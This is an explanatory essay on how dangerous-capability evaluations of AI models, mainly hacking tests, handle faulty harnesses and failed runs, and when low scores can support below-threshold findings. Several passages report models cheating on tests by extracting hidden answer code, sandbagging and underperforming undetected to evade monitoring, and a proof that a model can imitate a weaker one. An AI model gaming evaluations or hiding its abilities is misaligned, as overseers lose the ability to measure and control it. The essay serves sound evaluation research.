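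A developer may know about faults that an outside evaluator would miss. A day after OpenAI confirmed which version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was final, it told METR that a bug might have affected that version and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR might never have discovered the problem from the transcripts.

METR has had different problems with the newest models. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating attempts were counted as failures, 71 hours if they were discarded, and more than 270 hours if they were counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Repairing failed runs would not have resolved the uncertainty, which was about which successes to accept.

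The same month, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on the model's capabilities, because it did not have enough hard tasks ready. It judged that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. For Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests of its own. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest survey of public models, describes the abilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure". Repairing a test setup makes the remaining failures more informative, but it can't help much when the strongest models fail few tasks.

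### OpenAI's playbook

OpenAI now endorses much of this view in its guidance for outside evaluators. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, published in May 2026, advises them to match the harness to the claim they want to make.

| Claim | Appropriate harness | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| A model can do a type of task when testers draw out its best performance | The strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget a capable user would reasonably use | The tools, guidance and budget, and why the setup is a credible proxy for the capability |
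| One model outperforms another | One shared harness, or a fixed set chosen in advance, with the same tasks, scoring and budget | The shared setup, its costs and its known limitations |
| A model's safeguards withstand attack | A setup designed to produce the strongest credible attack by the relevant adversary | The safeguards tested, the attack strategy, the harness and the budget |

A finding that a model is below a threshold is a claim about what the model can do, so it calls for the strongest credible setup. A shared harness may rank two models fairly and still understate what both can do. For example, in OpenAI's own hacking tests, GPT-5.5 did better on cyber ranges when the harness condensed earlier parts of a long run while keeping the important information. OpenAI writes that "avoidable under-elicitation is a measurement failure", because a score lowered by the setup does not measure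 the model's capability.

OpenAI is less specific than METR about what to do with a failed run, and does not say when to rerun a task or count it as solved. It lists missing files and unreliable tools among the standard threats to a result, along with refusals, sandbagging and cheating. It wants evaluators to report how they checked for these problems and how confirmed cases affected the score. It gives as much attention to scores that are too high as to scores that are too low, and cites METR's decision to cut its estimate for GPT-5.4 from about 13 hours to about 6 after discounting successes obtained by cheating.

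OpenAI asks people evaluating its models' capabilities to treat Codex, its coding agent, as a "common floor". They should run at least one baseline in Codex, since users are likely to rely on it, and not test only through a stripped-down interface. OpenAI also advises evaluators on how to get the best performance from its models. A Codex baseline protects against a weak improvised harness, but Codex is not always the strongest option. In METR's tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the estimated time horizon with Codex was below an hour, far less than with METR's own harness. METR could not use exactly the same tasks for both, and suspected that Codex was designed for a different way of working. An evaluator who used only Codex would have badly underestimated the model on those tasks.

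OpenAI acknowledges that a custom harness for every task and model would be ideal but is currently impractical. It says that if a score is still rising as the budget grows, evaluators should present it as performance with that harness and budget, and as a lower bound on what the model can do. AISI's cyber range scores, for instance, were still rising at 100 million tokens, the largest budget in the tests that OpenAI cites.

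The rule makes below-threshold findings harder to justify, because a model's true ability may be above the threshold even when the lower bound is below it. Evaluators would need to see the score level off below the threshold or rely on other evidence, as METR did with past trends. Even a score that has levelled off may rise again in a better harness. The playbook limits the search to what "a capable user would reasonably use", but OpenAI does not specify how skilled that user is or how much money they have.

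## The view that the setup should be fixed in advance and match a stated attacker

People who hold this view also want working tools, but they want evaluators to decide before the test when to stop improving the setup. Evaluators first specify an attacker, such as a novice with a laptop or a criminal group with $10,000 to spend. They give the model the tools, budget and help that this attacker would have, freeze the setup, run the test and report whatever score results. The "capable user" in OpenAI's playbook is a loosely defined attacker of this kind.

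### Comparing one model with another

A developer testing a new model usually wants to know whether it is more dangerous than the last one. If engineers spend a month tuning a harness for the new model but test the old model in last year's harness, the difference in scores reflects both the better model and the better engineering.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that this happens throughout the testing of AI agents. Their evidence comes from coding benchmarks, not hacking tests, though in both a model works through many steps with tools. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software engineering tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in the standard harness used for Scale AI's public leaderboard and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That 9.5-point gap is about twice the 4.9-point spread among the six leading models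 in the standard harness.

The 55.4% is less reliable than the 45.9%. The software company Quesma (2026) marks the 55.4% as self-reported, and Augment Code, which sells a competing coding agent, got 49.75% when it ran the same combination. Using Augment Code's figure, the harness accounts for less than four points, smaller than the spread between the models.

The largest swing that Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite is nearly 48 percentage points. It comes from a project in which Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (*Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, 2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, none in cybersecurity, and compared specialised harnesses with their own general-purpose one. The project's results page for one OpenAI model, *o4-mini High (April 2025)*, shows that it solved 50% of the tasks on a small coding benchmark in the specialised harness and 2% in the general one. The benchmark has only 50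 tasks, and its leaderboard, *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, lists a single run for most entries, but chance can't plausibly explain a fall from 25 solved tasks to one.

This example supports fair comparison, but it also shows that a fixed harness can badly understate a model's ability. Because o4-mini solved half the tasks in the specialised harness, it clearly has some of the skill they require. If evaluators had adopted the general harness as their common standard, they would have recorded it as almost unable to do the work. The choice of harness would also have changed the models' ranking. GPT-5 scored 46% in the specialised harness, slightly behind o4-mini, and 12% in the general one, well ahead of it.

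Public leaderboards compare harnesses that differ in many ways at once, so Zhang, Xu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They tested three models in three harnesses on the same 100 coding tasks and ran each combination twice. The minimal harness did not condense long histories or retry failed tool calls. The improved harness did both, and the full harness added self-checks, detection of repeated actions and a way to return to an earlier state. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

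| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Scores changed by 8.5 to 13 points when the same model ran in a different harness, and by 2.5 to 5 points when a different model ran in the same harness. The variance between harnesses was on average 7.8 times the variance between models. That ratio partly reflects the design, since the experimenters picked three models with similar scores on a coding leaderboard and three harnesses that were meant to differ, and they do not claim that it holds elsewhere. They also found that two models changed order between two harnesses in six of nine comparisons, but some of these changes depend on very small differences in score. For example, in the improved harness, Kimi K2.6 had 118 successful attempts and GPT-5.4 had 117.

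Scores can differ much less between well-developed harnesses. Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents, describes a September 2026 test in which a team at the research institute imec ran two open models through three established harnesses on 64 SWE-bench Pro tasks. One model solved 33, 31 and 28 tasks, and the other solved 33, 32 and 32.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept two designs for comparing models. Evaluators can use one fixed harness for every model, or they can run at least two models in at least two harnesses and report how much the model and the harness each affect the results. Either way, evaluators should publish a "harness card" listing details including the tools, limits, retry rules and checks. The second design is more useful for a below-threshold finding because it shows whether a low score persists when the harness changes.

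A harness fixed in advance keeps any faults it has. A developer reported in July 2026 that one way of running SWE-bench Pro had a 60-second time limit on reading results, so tasks with slower test suites were counted as unsolved without any visible error. The fault would affect every model run that way, but it would lower scores more for models that solved those tasks. A harness also distorts the trend across models if it suits new ones better than old ones. In the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, OpenAI's models did better in OpenAI's own Codex than in a common command-line harness, by 25% for GPT-5 but only 4% for the later GPT-5.4. Progress between the two models therefore looked larger in the common harness than in Codex.

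### Time Horizon 1.1

METR faced the problem of comparing scores across setups when it moved its time-horizon estimates from a platform called Vivaria to Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI, and enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks. A Vivaria score and an Inspect score might differ only because of the platform, so METR re-evaluated models on Inspect and published the new estimates as Time Horizon 1.1. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a statistical analysis of METR's data, reports that only 1,707 of the 24,008 runs in the new release also appear in the old one, which gives a sense of the work involved.

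The comparison with human testers is another reason to keep the tasks fixed. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains that people and AI systems get the same instructions, submit answers in the same way and are scored by the same program. METR measures the length of most tasks by how long people took to complete them. If it rewrote a task's instructions to help a struggling model, the human time would no longer apply to the task the model attempted.

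METR instead chooses a harness for each model using the development set, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It has mostly used two general harnesses. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again, while Triframe has the model propose several actions and rate them before carrying one out. In preliminary tests, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe.

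In *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a critic objected that METR's harness was almost certainly worse than Claude Code and Codex, so METR was missing much of the recent progress. The critic granted that using a different harness for each model would measure something else, and suggested doing both. In February 2026, METR (2026) had compared both products with its own harnesses, ReAct and Triframe, on the new task set and found no significant difference. When METR resampled the data to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed the estimate.

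For these two models, using a general harness chosen in advance reduced performance little, if at all, compared with using a product that its developer had tuned for them. The result is reassuring for software tasks, but it doesn't show that the same harnesses would suit hacking tasks that depend on debuggers or long sessions with a remote server.

### The freedom to keep repairing

Open-ended repair gives evaluators many chances to change a score unintentionally. Suppose a model has a 0.40 chance of success on each task, the threshold is 0.50, and evaluators try ten versions of a harness on the same 50 tasks. Even if the versions are equally good, their scores will vary by chance, and the best of the ten will average about 0.51. Reporting that score would put the model over the threshold by luck. METR's separate test set guards against this if evaluators choose the version first and run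 only that one on the test tasks.

Selective reruns do similar damage. If evaluators rerun every failed task once because something looked wrong, and nothing was, the expected score rises from 0.40 to

0.40 + (0.60 × 0.40) = 0.64

The model has had a second attempt at the tasks it failed. The result is a valid measurement only if the threshold allows two attempts.

Both problems have occurred in benchmark testing. Kapoor and colleagues had already paid for runs with one customer-service harness when they found that its prompt contained examples from the benchmark itself, and they had to discard the results. According to Morph, someone who had submitted a SWE-bench Pro result of 570 solved tasks out of 731 asked Scale in September 2026 not to publish it. Seven of the solutions came after failed attempts at the same tasks, and 371 entries contained traces that matched later public code or public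 tests.

In a safety test, errors that raise the score are at least on the cautious side. But a developer that hopes for a low score can use the same freedom to stop improving the harness as soon as the failures look genuine. Even two honest teams could disagree about when they have reached the stopping point in METR's guidelines. Writing down a stopping rule beforehand removes some of this discretion.

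METR's February comparison included a one-sided search of this kind. Its researcher read transcripts of tasks on which Claude Code or Codex had done much worse than METR's own harnesses, found that the scoring program had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, and re-scored them. The researcher doesn't describe a similar search for faults that had hurt METR's harnesses. The corrections could only help Claude Code and Codex, so they don't undermine the finding that neither did significantly better than METR's harnesses. If one of them had narrowly won, the one-sided search could have been the reason.

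Evaluators can follow this view and still repair known bugs. They can decide before the test which faults count, look for them in both successful and failed runs, and rerun every affected attempt. Setting the rules in advance is a stronger idea than freezing the software, because nobody can list every bug beforehand.

### What a realistic attacker changes

A perfected setup may not match any real attacker, because real attackers also have tools that crash, pay for tokens and servers, and face defenders who patch their systems and look for intruders.

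Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue more broadly that risk depends on how often attackers would use an ability and how much harm would follow, and that a benchmark score is only partial evidence about the first. They expect attackers to adopt an AI tool if it cuts costs, lets them attack more targets, requires little expertise or helps them avoid detection. The harm depends on who the attackers are, whether the tool makes new kinds of attack possible, and how many more people can carry out attacks with it.

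Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example of a mismatch is phishing. Studies had shown that language models could write convincing phishing emails, yet the FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. Another group's count of phishing dropped when a service offering free web domains shut down. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not the main obstacle for attackers, though they say slow adoption could also explain the figures.

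They also wrote 100 technical questions that an attacker might ask a chatbot. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered at least 90% of them without refusing, and between 33% and 55% of the answers were correct. Lukošiūtė and Swanda nevertheless judged the risk moderate, because the help sped up known techniques and the user still needed technical knowledge.

The argument gives evaluators a reason to discount a high score, but not a reason to trust a low one. A model that can do something attackers have not yet found worthwhile still has that ability, and a change in prices or tools could make using it worthwhile. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that risk assessments can miss such changes, that a benchmark's harness is only one possible configuration, and that attackers might build a more effective one.

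Some of their evidence is also out of date. In September 2025, attackers compromised several networks with an agent that was built on Claude and used open-source security tools, even though their setup was imperfect and the model's reasoning was flawed.

### Expected cost per success

Money offers a way to make the stated attacker precise. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful ones. If a model solves a task in 5% of attempts and each attempt costs $50, the expected cost is

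$50 ÷ 0.05 = $1,000

At $50 per attempt, a model with a 5% success rate costs an attacker an average of $1,000 per success. Many criminals can afford that, so the model may be more dangerous than its success rate suggests. Some attackers would have to spend more, since about 36% would still have no success after 20 attempts.

In one of Irregular's own challenges, a leading model exploited a misused cryptographic scheme in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 per run, or $224 per success. In a harder one, the model had to move through a network and exploit a known flaw. It succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 per run, or $965 per success. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat tasks with such manageable costs as practically solved.

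The measure fits attackers with limited money who can try many targets, repeat failed attempts and face few consequences when caught. It fits a state intelligence service much less well. A team attacking one sensitive system may get only a few attempts before defenders notice, so the chance of early success matters more than the price.

When a model never succeeds, Irregular wants evaluators to report how much they spent before giving up, because a task unsolved after $10,000 is different from one abandoned after $2. If each attempt costs $50, evaluators need 59 failures in a row, at a total cost of $2,950, before they can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 5% and the expected cost per success is therefore above $1,000. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that no fault blocks all of them.

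Irregular recommends a buffer for attackers who have better agents or find cheaper ways to get results, but does not say how large it should be. It also notes that prices fall, so a challenge that costs $500 to solve today might cost $50 in a year. But an attacker who can't reproduce the evaluators' harness, or who faces active defenders, would pay more than the estimate.

### Friction that attackers can pay to remove

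Proponents of realism are right that attackers face obstacles, but these are rarely the same as the obstacles in a sandbox. In a faulty sandbox, a model may fail because of a missing file, a dead server or a scoring program that rejects a correct answer over an extra space. Leaving such faults in place doesn't simulate the monitoring software, changing passwords and staff responding to alarms that a criminal would face. To find out whether those defenses would stop the model, evaluators have to include them in the test.

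Attackers also have an incentive to fix their own tools. Suppose unreliable tools hold an agent's success rate at 1%, so that at $50 an attempt each success costs an average of $5,000. If paying a programmer $2,000 to repair the harness raises the success rate to 5%, the first success costs an average of $3,000 including the repair, and later ones average $1,000. The repair saves money on average even if the attacker wants only one success. A frozen setup leaves out that option unless the evaluators include repairs in the stated budget.

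Two studies from RAND, an American research organisation, show how quickly a stated attacker can become outdated. The first, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), reports a randomised trial run for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The trial gave 157 people of varying skill a series of hacking challenges, and half of the participants had help from AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Half of those with AI had requests refused, which is friction that such users would really face.

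Most of the measured benefits were not statistically significant. On the easiest of three complete attacks, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Hardly anyone finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. The setup matched a specific kind of attacker, and it produced a reasonable below-threshold finding for people using those chatbots.

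RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running two newer Anthropic models, Sonnet and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, using prompts that contained no meaningful hacking knowledge. A person had to step in only to get around hung processes, which also used up whole runs in some of the hacking harnesses described earlier. A novice could plausibly do this, but an unattended test might have recorded a failure.

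Both the model and the harness changed between the studies, and the agent took over work that people had done in the first study, so RAND's results can't show how much each change contributed. In at least one case, a model also saved time and money by using progress that a different model had left on the target. Still, RAND concludes that these attacks are now within reach of anyone who can install Claude Code. The trial's results appeared in May 2026 and the re-test's in June, so the chatbot user in the trial already represented a novice attacker poorly when the trial's results came out.

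Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders, who can detect an attack and respond. They warn that such tests cost more to build and that the results depend on how skilled the defenders are. The test setup would need to describe the defenders as clearly as the attacker, because a model that fails against an expert security team might succeed against a small company with no security staff.

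## The view that failed tests cannot establish that a model is below a threshold

Sceptics argue that failed tests cannot prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, even if evaluators repair the test setup or match it to a stated attacker. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) set out this view in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies extreme risks from AI. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, calls the view a commonplace. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) offers a milder version, in which current tests are "not yet sufficient" to rule out a harmful ability but might become so.

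### From failed tests to a lower bound

To find that a model is below a threshold, evaluators must establish an upper bound on what it can do. A success sets a lower bound, since a model that has broken into a server can do at least that. A failure shows only that the model did not succeed with one combination of prompts, tools, limits and training. *Frontier Lag* (2026) points out that if a claim about ability leaves out this combination, it is really a claim about a testing configuration.

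Evaluators try only a few of an enormous number of combinations, and Barnett and Thiergart know of no principled way to tell whether any of them brought out the model's best performance. They cite a hacking benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo's score rose many times over when a different team built a new harness. Fixing a harness raises the lower bound on the model's ability, but nobody can tell how far the true ability still lies above it. METR allows for this in its guidelines by asking evaluators to state only that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically.

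Attackers can also automate the search for a better harness. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, describe AgentFlow, which proposes changes to a harness while the model stays the same. Using an open-weight model, it found ten previously unknown flaws in a production web browser, and the browser's maker confirmed all ten. The search used 192 graphics processors for a week. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, that would cost about $65,000, too much for most novices but not for an organised criminal group.

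A harness can even supply skill that the model lacks. Riegler and colleagues built conventional security tools around a very small model, and the system found all nine flaws they had planted in a program. When they removed the hand-built parts, the model could not trigger any of the nine. An upper bound on what a model could do with any possible harness would therefore include abilities that come almost entirely from the harness.

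Failed tests can be evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill, even if they never prove it. Suppose evaluators think a model is equally likely to have or lack the skill, and that a good test would miss the skill, if present, 20% of the time. If the model fails the test, the probability that it has the skill drops from 50% to about 17%. If it also fails a second test whose misses are independent of the first, the probability drops to about 4%. But suppose half of the misses come from a blind spot common to every test the team can devise, such as an attack technique that nobody on the team knows. Then the probability stays above about 9%, however many tests the model fails. The sceptical case depends largely on the size of that blind spot, which evaluators cannot work out from the failures.

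### When elicitation can bound risk

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how to bound the harm from a particular model in a particular deployment, which may not require bounding everything the model could ever do. Evaluators choose a measure of that harm, build similar test tasks, draw out the model's best performance on them, and extrapolate to the deployment.

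Redwood Research distinguishes two ways the real harm could exceed the estimate. First, people may get more out of the model than the evaluators did, by fine-tuning it or building a better harness. "Human-bounding" elicitation addresses this. Second, the model may behave more dangerously in use than it did in the test, for instance because it was sandbagging. "Generalization-bounding" elicitation addresses this. In both cases, evaluators test a stand-in that is at least as dangerous as the person or model it represents.

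Evaluators use a red team to attack the system as human adversaries would. If the team fails, evaluators can infer that real attackers would fail too, provided the team is more capable than those attackers. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably be more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists likely to misuse a model. The team also needs a working harness, because broken tools could make skilled testers fail where attackers with working tools would succeed.

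The bound holds only while the model and the tools used with it stay the same. No red team can anticipate everything that AI researchers will invent after a model's release, so the developer has to repeat the tests as harnesses and training methods improve. If a later test finds more dangerous capabilities, the developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but not one whose weights it has published.

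Barnett and Thiergart accept nearly the same exception for human misuse. They agree that evaluators could in principle assess this risk by outperforming the attackers, for example by testing a version without safety training or fine-tuning the model in ways that outsiders can't. Evaluators lose that advantage if someone steals or publishes the weights. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not a state agency, whose abilities are secret and hard to estimate. They differ from Redwood Research mainly in how often they expect evaluators to meet the conditions for this exception. In 2024 they thought it extremely likely that existing tests overlooked important threats or failed to reveal some of what models could do.

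Bounding the model's own behaviour is harder. Evaluators first list reasons a model might underperform, such as sandbagging, reluctance to cause harm, or imitating people when a less human strategy would work better. General training to be helpful may remove most of these habits. Evaluators must also either show that sandbagging is unlikely or fine-tune the model on similar dangerous tasks until the sandbagging stops. Fine-tuning works only if the model also sandbags on the training tasks, the training penalises it for doing so, and the penalty removes the habit. If evaluators train the model on five dangerous tasks and test it on five others, a model that sandbags on only one of the test tasks may never be penalised.

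Redwood Research thought that models at the time could not sandbag in such a targeted way, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could underperform undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. Mahran proves that no behavioural test can detect some forms of concealment. If a model can tell apart every pair of inputs that its evaluator can, and knows how the evaluator perceives them, it can imitate a weaker model exactly, and pushing it harder will not expose the imitation. The proof concerns models that hide their ability, so it does not apply to a model that tries its best in a sandbox without a debugger. Evaluators may discover what that model can do by installing one.

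### Safeguards before proof

Sceptics want developers to apply the stronger safeguards if tests cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold. Riegler and colleagues doubt that restricting access to a model is enough, but they call it a "rational hedge" for a provider that cannot establish an upper limit on what others will get the model to do.

Anthropic took this approach in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against helping people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its policy required these protections for any model that had reached the threshold or that Anthropic had not yet determined was "sufficiently far below" it. Anthropic had concluded that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, but had not settled the question for Opus 4.

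OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity partly because of the abilities it had demonstrated and partly as a precaution. The model had cleared the bar on all three benchmarks, which OpenAI calls "canary thresholds" because they serve as early warnings. OpenAI had not shown that the model could automate attacks on reasonably hardened targets, one of the abilities that define High. OpenAI's cyber ranges did not represent such targets, and the model failed every challenge in a set of multi-stage attack scenarios that Irregular ran. OpenAI did not use those failures to keep the model below High.

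A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) applied the same reasoning to a model with slightly weaker results. GPT-5.4 Thinking passed 11 of the 15 range scenarios, one fewer than GPT-5.3-Codex, and did worse on CVE-Bench. It still met every canary threshold, so OpenAI treated the model as High while acknowledging that it could not be certain the model had the relevant abilities. OpenAI added that its evaluations "represent a lower bound" on what the model could do.

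In the same document, however, OpenAI used test scores to rule out High capability in AI self-improvement, which it defines as matching a strong mid-career research engineer. One test consisted of 20 real problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day, and no model in the comparison scored above 8.33%. OpenAI had also placed earlier models, including GPT-5, below High in cybersecurity. It therefore takes the precaution only once a model has passed every early-warning test, and a faulty harness can keep a model from passing.

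On 7 August 2026, when OpenAI could not yet rule out that Astra had Critical capability, it tightened security and paused any internal work on the model that did not meet the new requirements. If OpenAI had waited until 1 September, when it announced that Astra had reached that level, some of this work could have continued under weaker controls for another 25 days.

### The costs of precaution

Precaution can disrupt legitimate work. When OpenAI introduced identity checks for riskier uses of GPT-5.3-Codex, it warned that its monitoring might affect developers and security professionals while it adjusted the system. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that the monitors sent suspicious requests to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking, and that repeated flags could lead OpenAI to redirect all of a user's requests. By April, users had reported dozens of false alarms. Without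 the total number of requests, these reports don't show how common the problem was. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to disrupt more work at launch than it ultimately wanted, sometimes work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

Whether these costs are worth paying depends on more than whether a developer can rule out a threshold. Let p be the probability that the model is above the threshold, H the harm that the safeguards would prevent if it is, and C the cost of the safeguards. They are worth applying if

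p × H > C

If H is 20 times C, the developer should apply the safeguards whenever p is above 5%. With the blind spot in the earlier example, p never falls below 9%, so the developer would apply them however many tests the model failed. If H is only five times C, the developer should apply them only when p is above 20%. A single failed test lowers p to 17%, which would be enough to justify releasing the model without the safeguards.

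When the potential harm is very large, precaution can make a threshold meaningless, because every model gets the same safeguards whatever its test results. Those safeguards are also hard to lift later. Anthropic said it might remove the extra protections from Opus 4 if it concluded that the model was below the threshold, but a consistent sceptic would deny that failed tests could support that conclusion.

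Anthropic (2026) described a related problem when it revised its safety policy in February. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. It applied the safeguards anyway, but because it was uncertain about the risk, it had only a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

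The public may also mistake a precaution for a finding. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that GPT-5.3-Codex "hits" High, although OpenAI had said it lacked definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks.

A safety margin may give similar protection with fewer resources. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model's hacking ability is too limited to pose an unacceptable risk. The developer starts with the least demanding way the model could cause serious harm, such as helping someone without technical expertise to perform like a cybersecurity apprentice. If the model cannot do even that, it is unlikely to enable more sophisticated attacks. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may keep better harnesses secret and that states may have private data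 for fine-tuning, so they suggest setting thresholds low enough that such improvements would not immediately make the model dangerous.

Users of a model well below the threshold then face no extra restrictions. But evaluators need evidence to set the size of the margin. If better setups had never more than doubled scores on similar tasks, evaluators could require a score below half the threshold. The increase that Barnett and Thiergart cite would have exceeded that margin several times over. Margins also shrink as models improve. Once a model passes the easy tasks, as Anthropic's did in biology, evaluators must rely on harder tests closer to the real danger.

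### The facts that divide the three views

The right margin depends on how far repairs move scores. If repairing a competent setup usually adds a few points, a harness chosen in advance and a modest margin should be enough for most findings. If it often multiplies the score, evaluators should keep repairing, and the sceptics have good reason to distrust a low score even after repairs. Riegler and colleagues cite a benchmark of command-line tasks on which the same model scored between about 20% and 80% in different public harnesses. That range includes weak harnesses, so it doesn't show how much further repair would improve a good harness's score.

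The effect may also fade as models improve. Barnett and Thiergart suggested that future models might depend less on specialised tools and harnesses because developers would train them to act as agents, though they called this prediction very uncertain. If they are right, a low score from a recent model in a general harness would be more reliable than the same score from an older one. But stronger models may make better use of large budgets and specialised tools, in which case a limited setup would understate their ability more.

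Evaluators also have to detect faults, whether they favour repairing the setup or keeping it fixed and excluding or repeating the affected runs. But transcripts may show no sign of a silent fault, such as a dropped command, and they cannot show what the model would have done with a tool that nobody thought to provide.

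## How much scores rose when hacking tests were re-run with better setups

An evaluator can find out what a model would have done with a missing tool by supplying the tool and re-running the test. Four published re-runs of hacking tests each report a low score before the change in setup and a high one after, but in most of them the setup wasn't the only thing that changed. Three date from 2024 and early 2025 and involve models that are now far behind the best. The fourth is from September 2026.

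### Project Naptime

Meta's *CyberSecEval 2* (2024), a set of security tests for language models, included tests of whether a model could exploit flaws in small programs. Meta generated these programs at random so that no model could have memorised the answers. In the buffer overflow tests, a program copied the user's input into a piece of memory too small to hold it. The model had to write an input that overwrote neighbouring data and made the program print a score it could not normally reach. In the advanced memory corruption tests, the input had to crash the program.

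Most models scored 0 on the buffer overflow tests. Meta concluded that language models had "a ways to go" and were unlikely in their present state to disrupt attack or defence.

Glazunov and Brand (2024), from Google's Project Zero team, which looks for unknown software flaws, thought Meta's tests were unrealistically hard. The model received the program's source code and had to reply with only the winning input. It could not write out its reasoning, run the program or revise an answer that was nearly right. This setup would not have met METR's minimum for a harness, which includes written reasoning and running commands.

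Glazunov and Brand re-ran both kinds of test in their own harness, Naptime. It gave the model a code browser for looking up functions, a Python interpreter for exact calculations, a debugger, and a tool for reporting success, which triggered an automatic check. The model had up to 20 independent attempts of up to 16 steps each.

They summarised the result as a rise in the top score from 0.05 to 1.00 on buffer overflow and from 0.24 to 0.76 on advanced memory corruption. GPT-4 Turbo achieved both new scores, reaching 1.00 within ten attempts and 0.76 with 20. The old scores came from single attempts. GPT-4 Turbo also scored the 0.05, but according to Meta's raw data, *exploit tests*, the 0.24 came from a different model, Mistral Small. GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.16 on that test.

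Fairer comparisons are possible because Glazunov and Brand also ran Meta's original prompt up to 20 times. They corrected the memory corruption tests in two ways. Since a program can misuse memory without crashing, they added AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops the program as soon as it detects the misuse. They also found that some programs crashed on any unexpected character, which was much easier to trigger than the intended flaw, so they repeated the tests without this shortcut. The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's scores.

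| Test | Setup | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | Original prompt | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Buffer overflow | Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Memory corruption | Original prompt, with crash detection | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Memory corruption | Naptime | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Memory corruption, shortcut removed | Original prompt, with crash detection | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
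| Memory corruption, shortcut removed | Naptime | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

On the buffer overflow tests, most of the gain came from the harness. A single attempt in Naptime scored 0.71, while 20 attempts with the original prompt scored 0.20. All the successes with the original prompt earned only partial credit, for an input of roughly the right length, and Glazunov and Brand expected scores from that approach to level off at about 0.50. More retries would therefore not have shown that the model could solve the tests completely. The ban on reasoning and tools limited every attempt, as a constant fault would.

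The memory corruption results are more mixed. Better crash detection alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score with a single attempt, from 0.16 to 0.32, so the original test had apparently missed about half of its successful inputs. The full Naptime harness added only another 0.04. Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse with the tools (0.26) than without them (0.28) on a single attempt. The tools helped more when the model could try repeatedly. With 20 attempts, GPT-4 Turbo's score was 0.34 higher in Naptime, or 0.23 higher with the shortcut removed.

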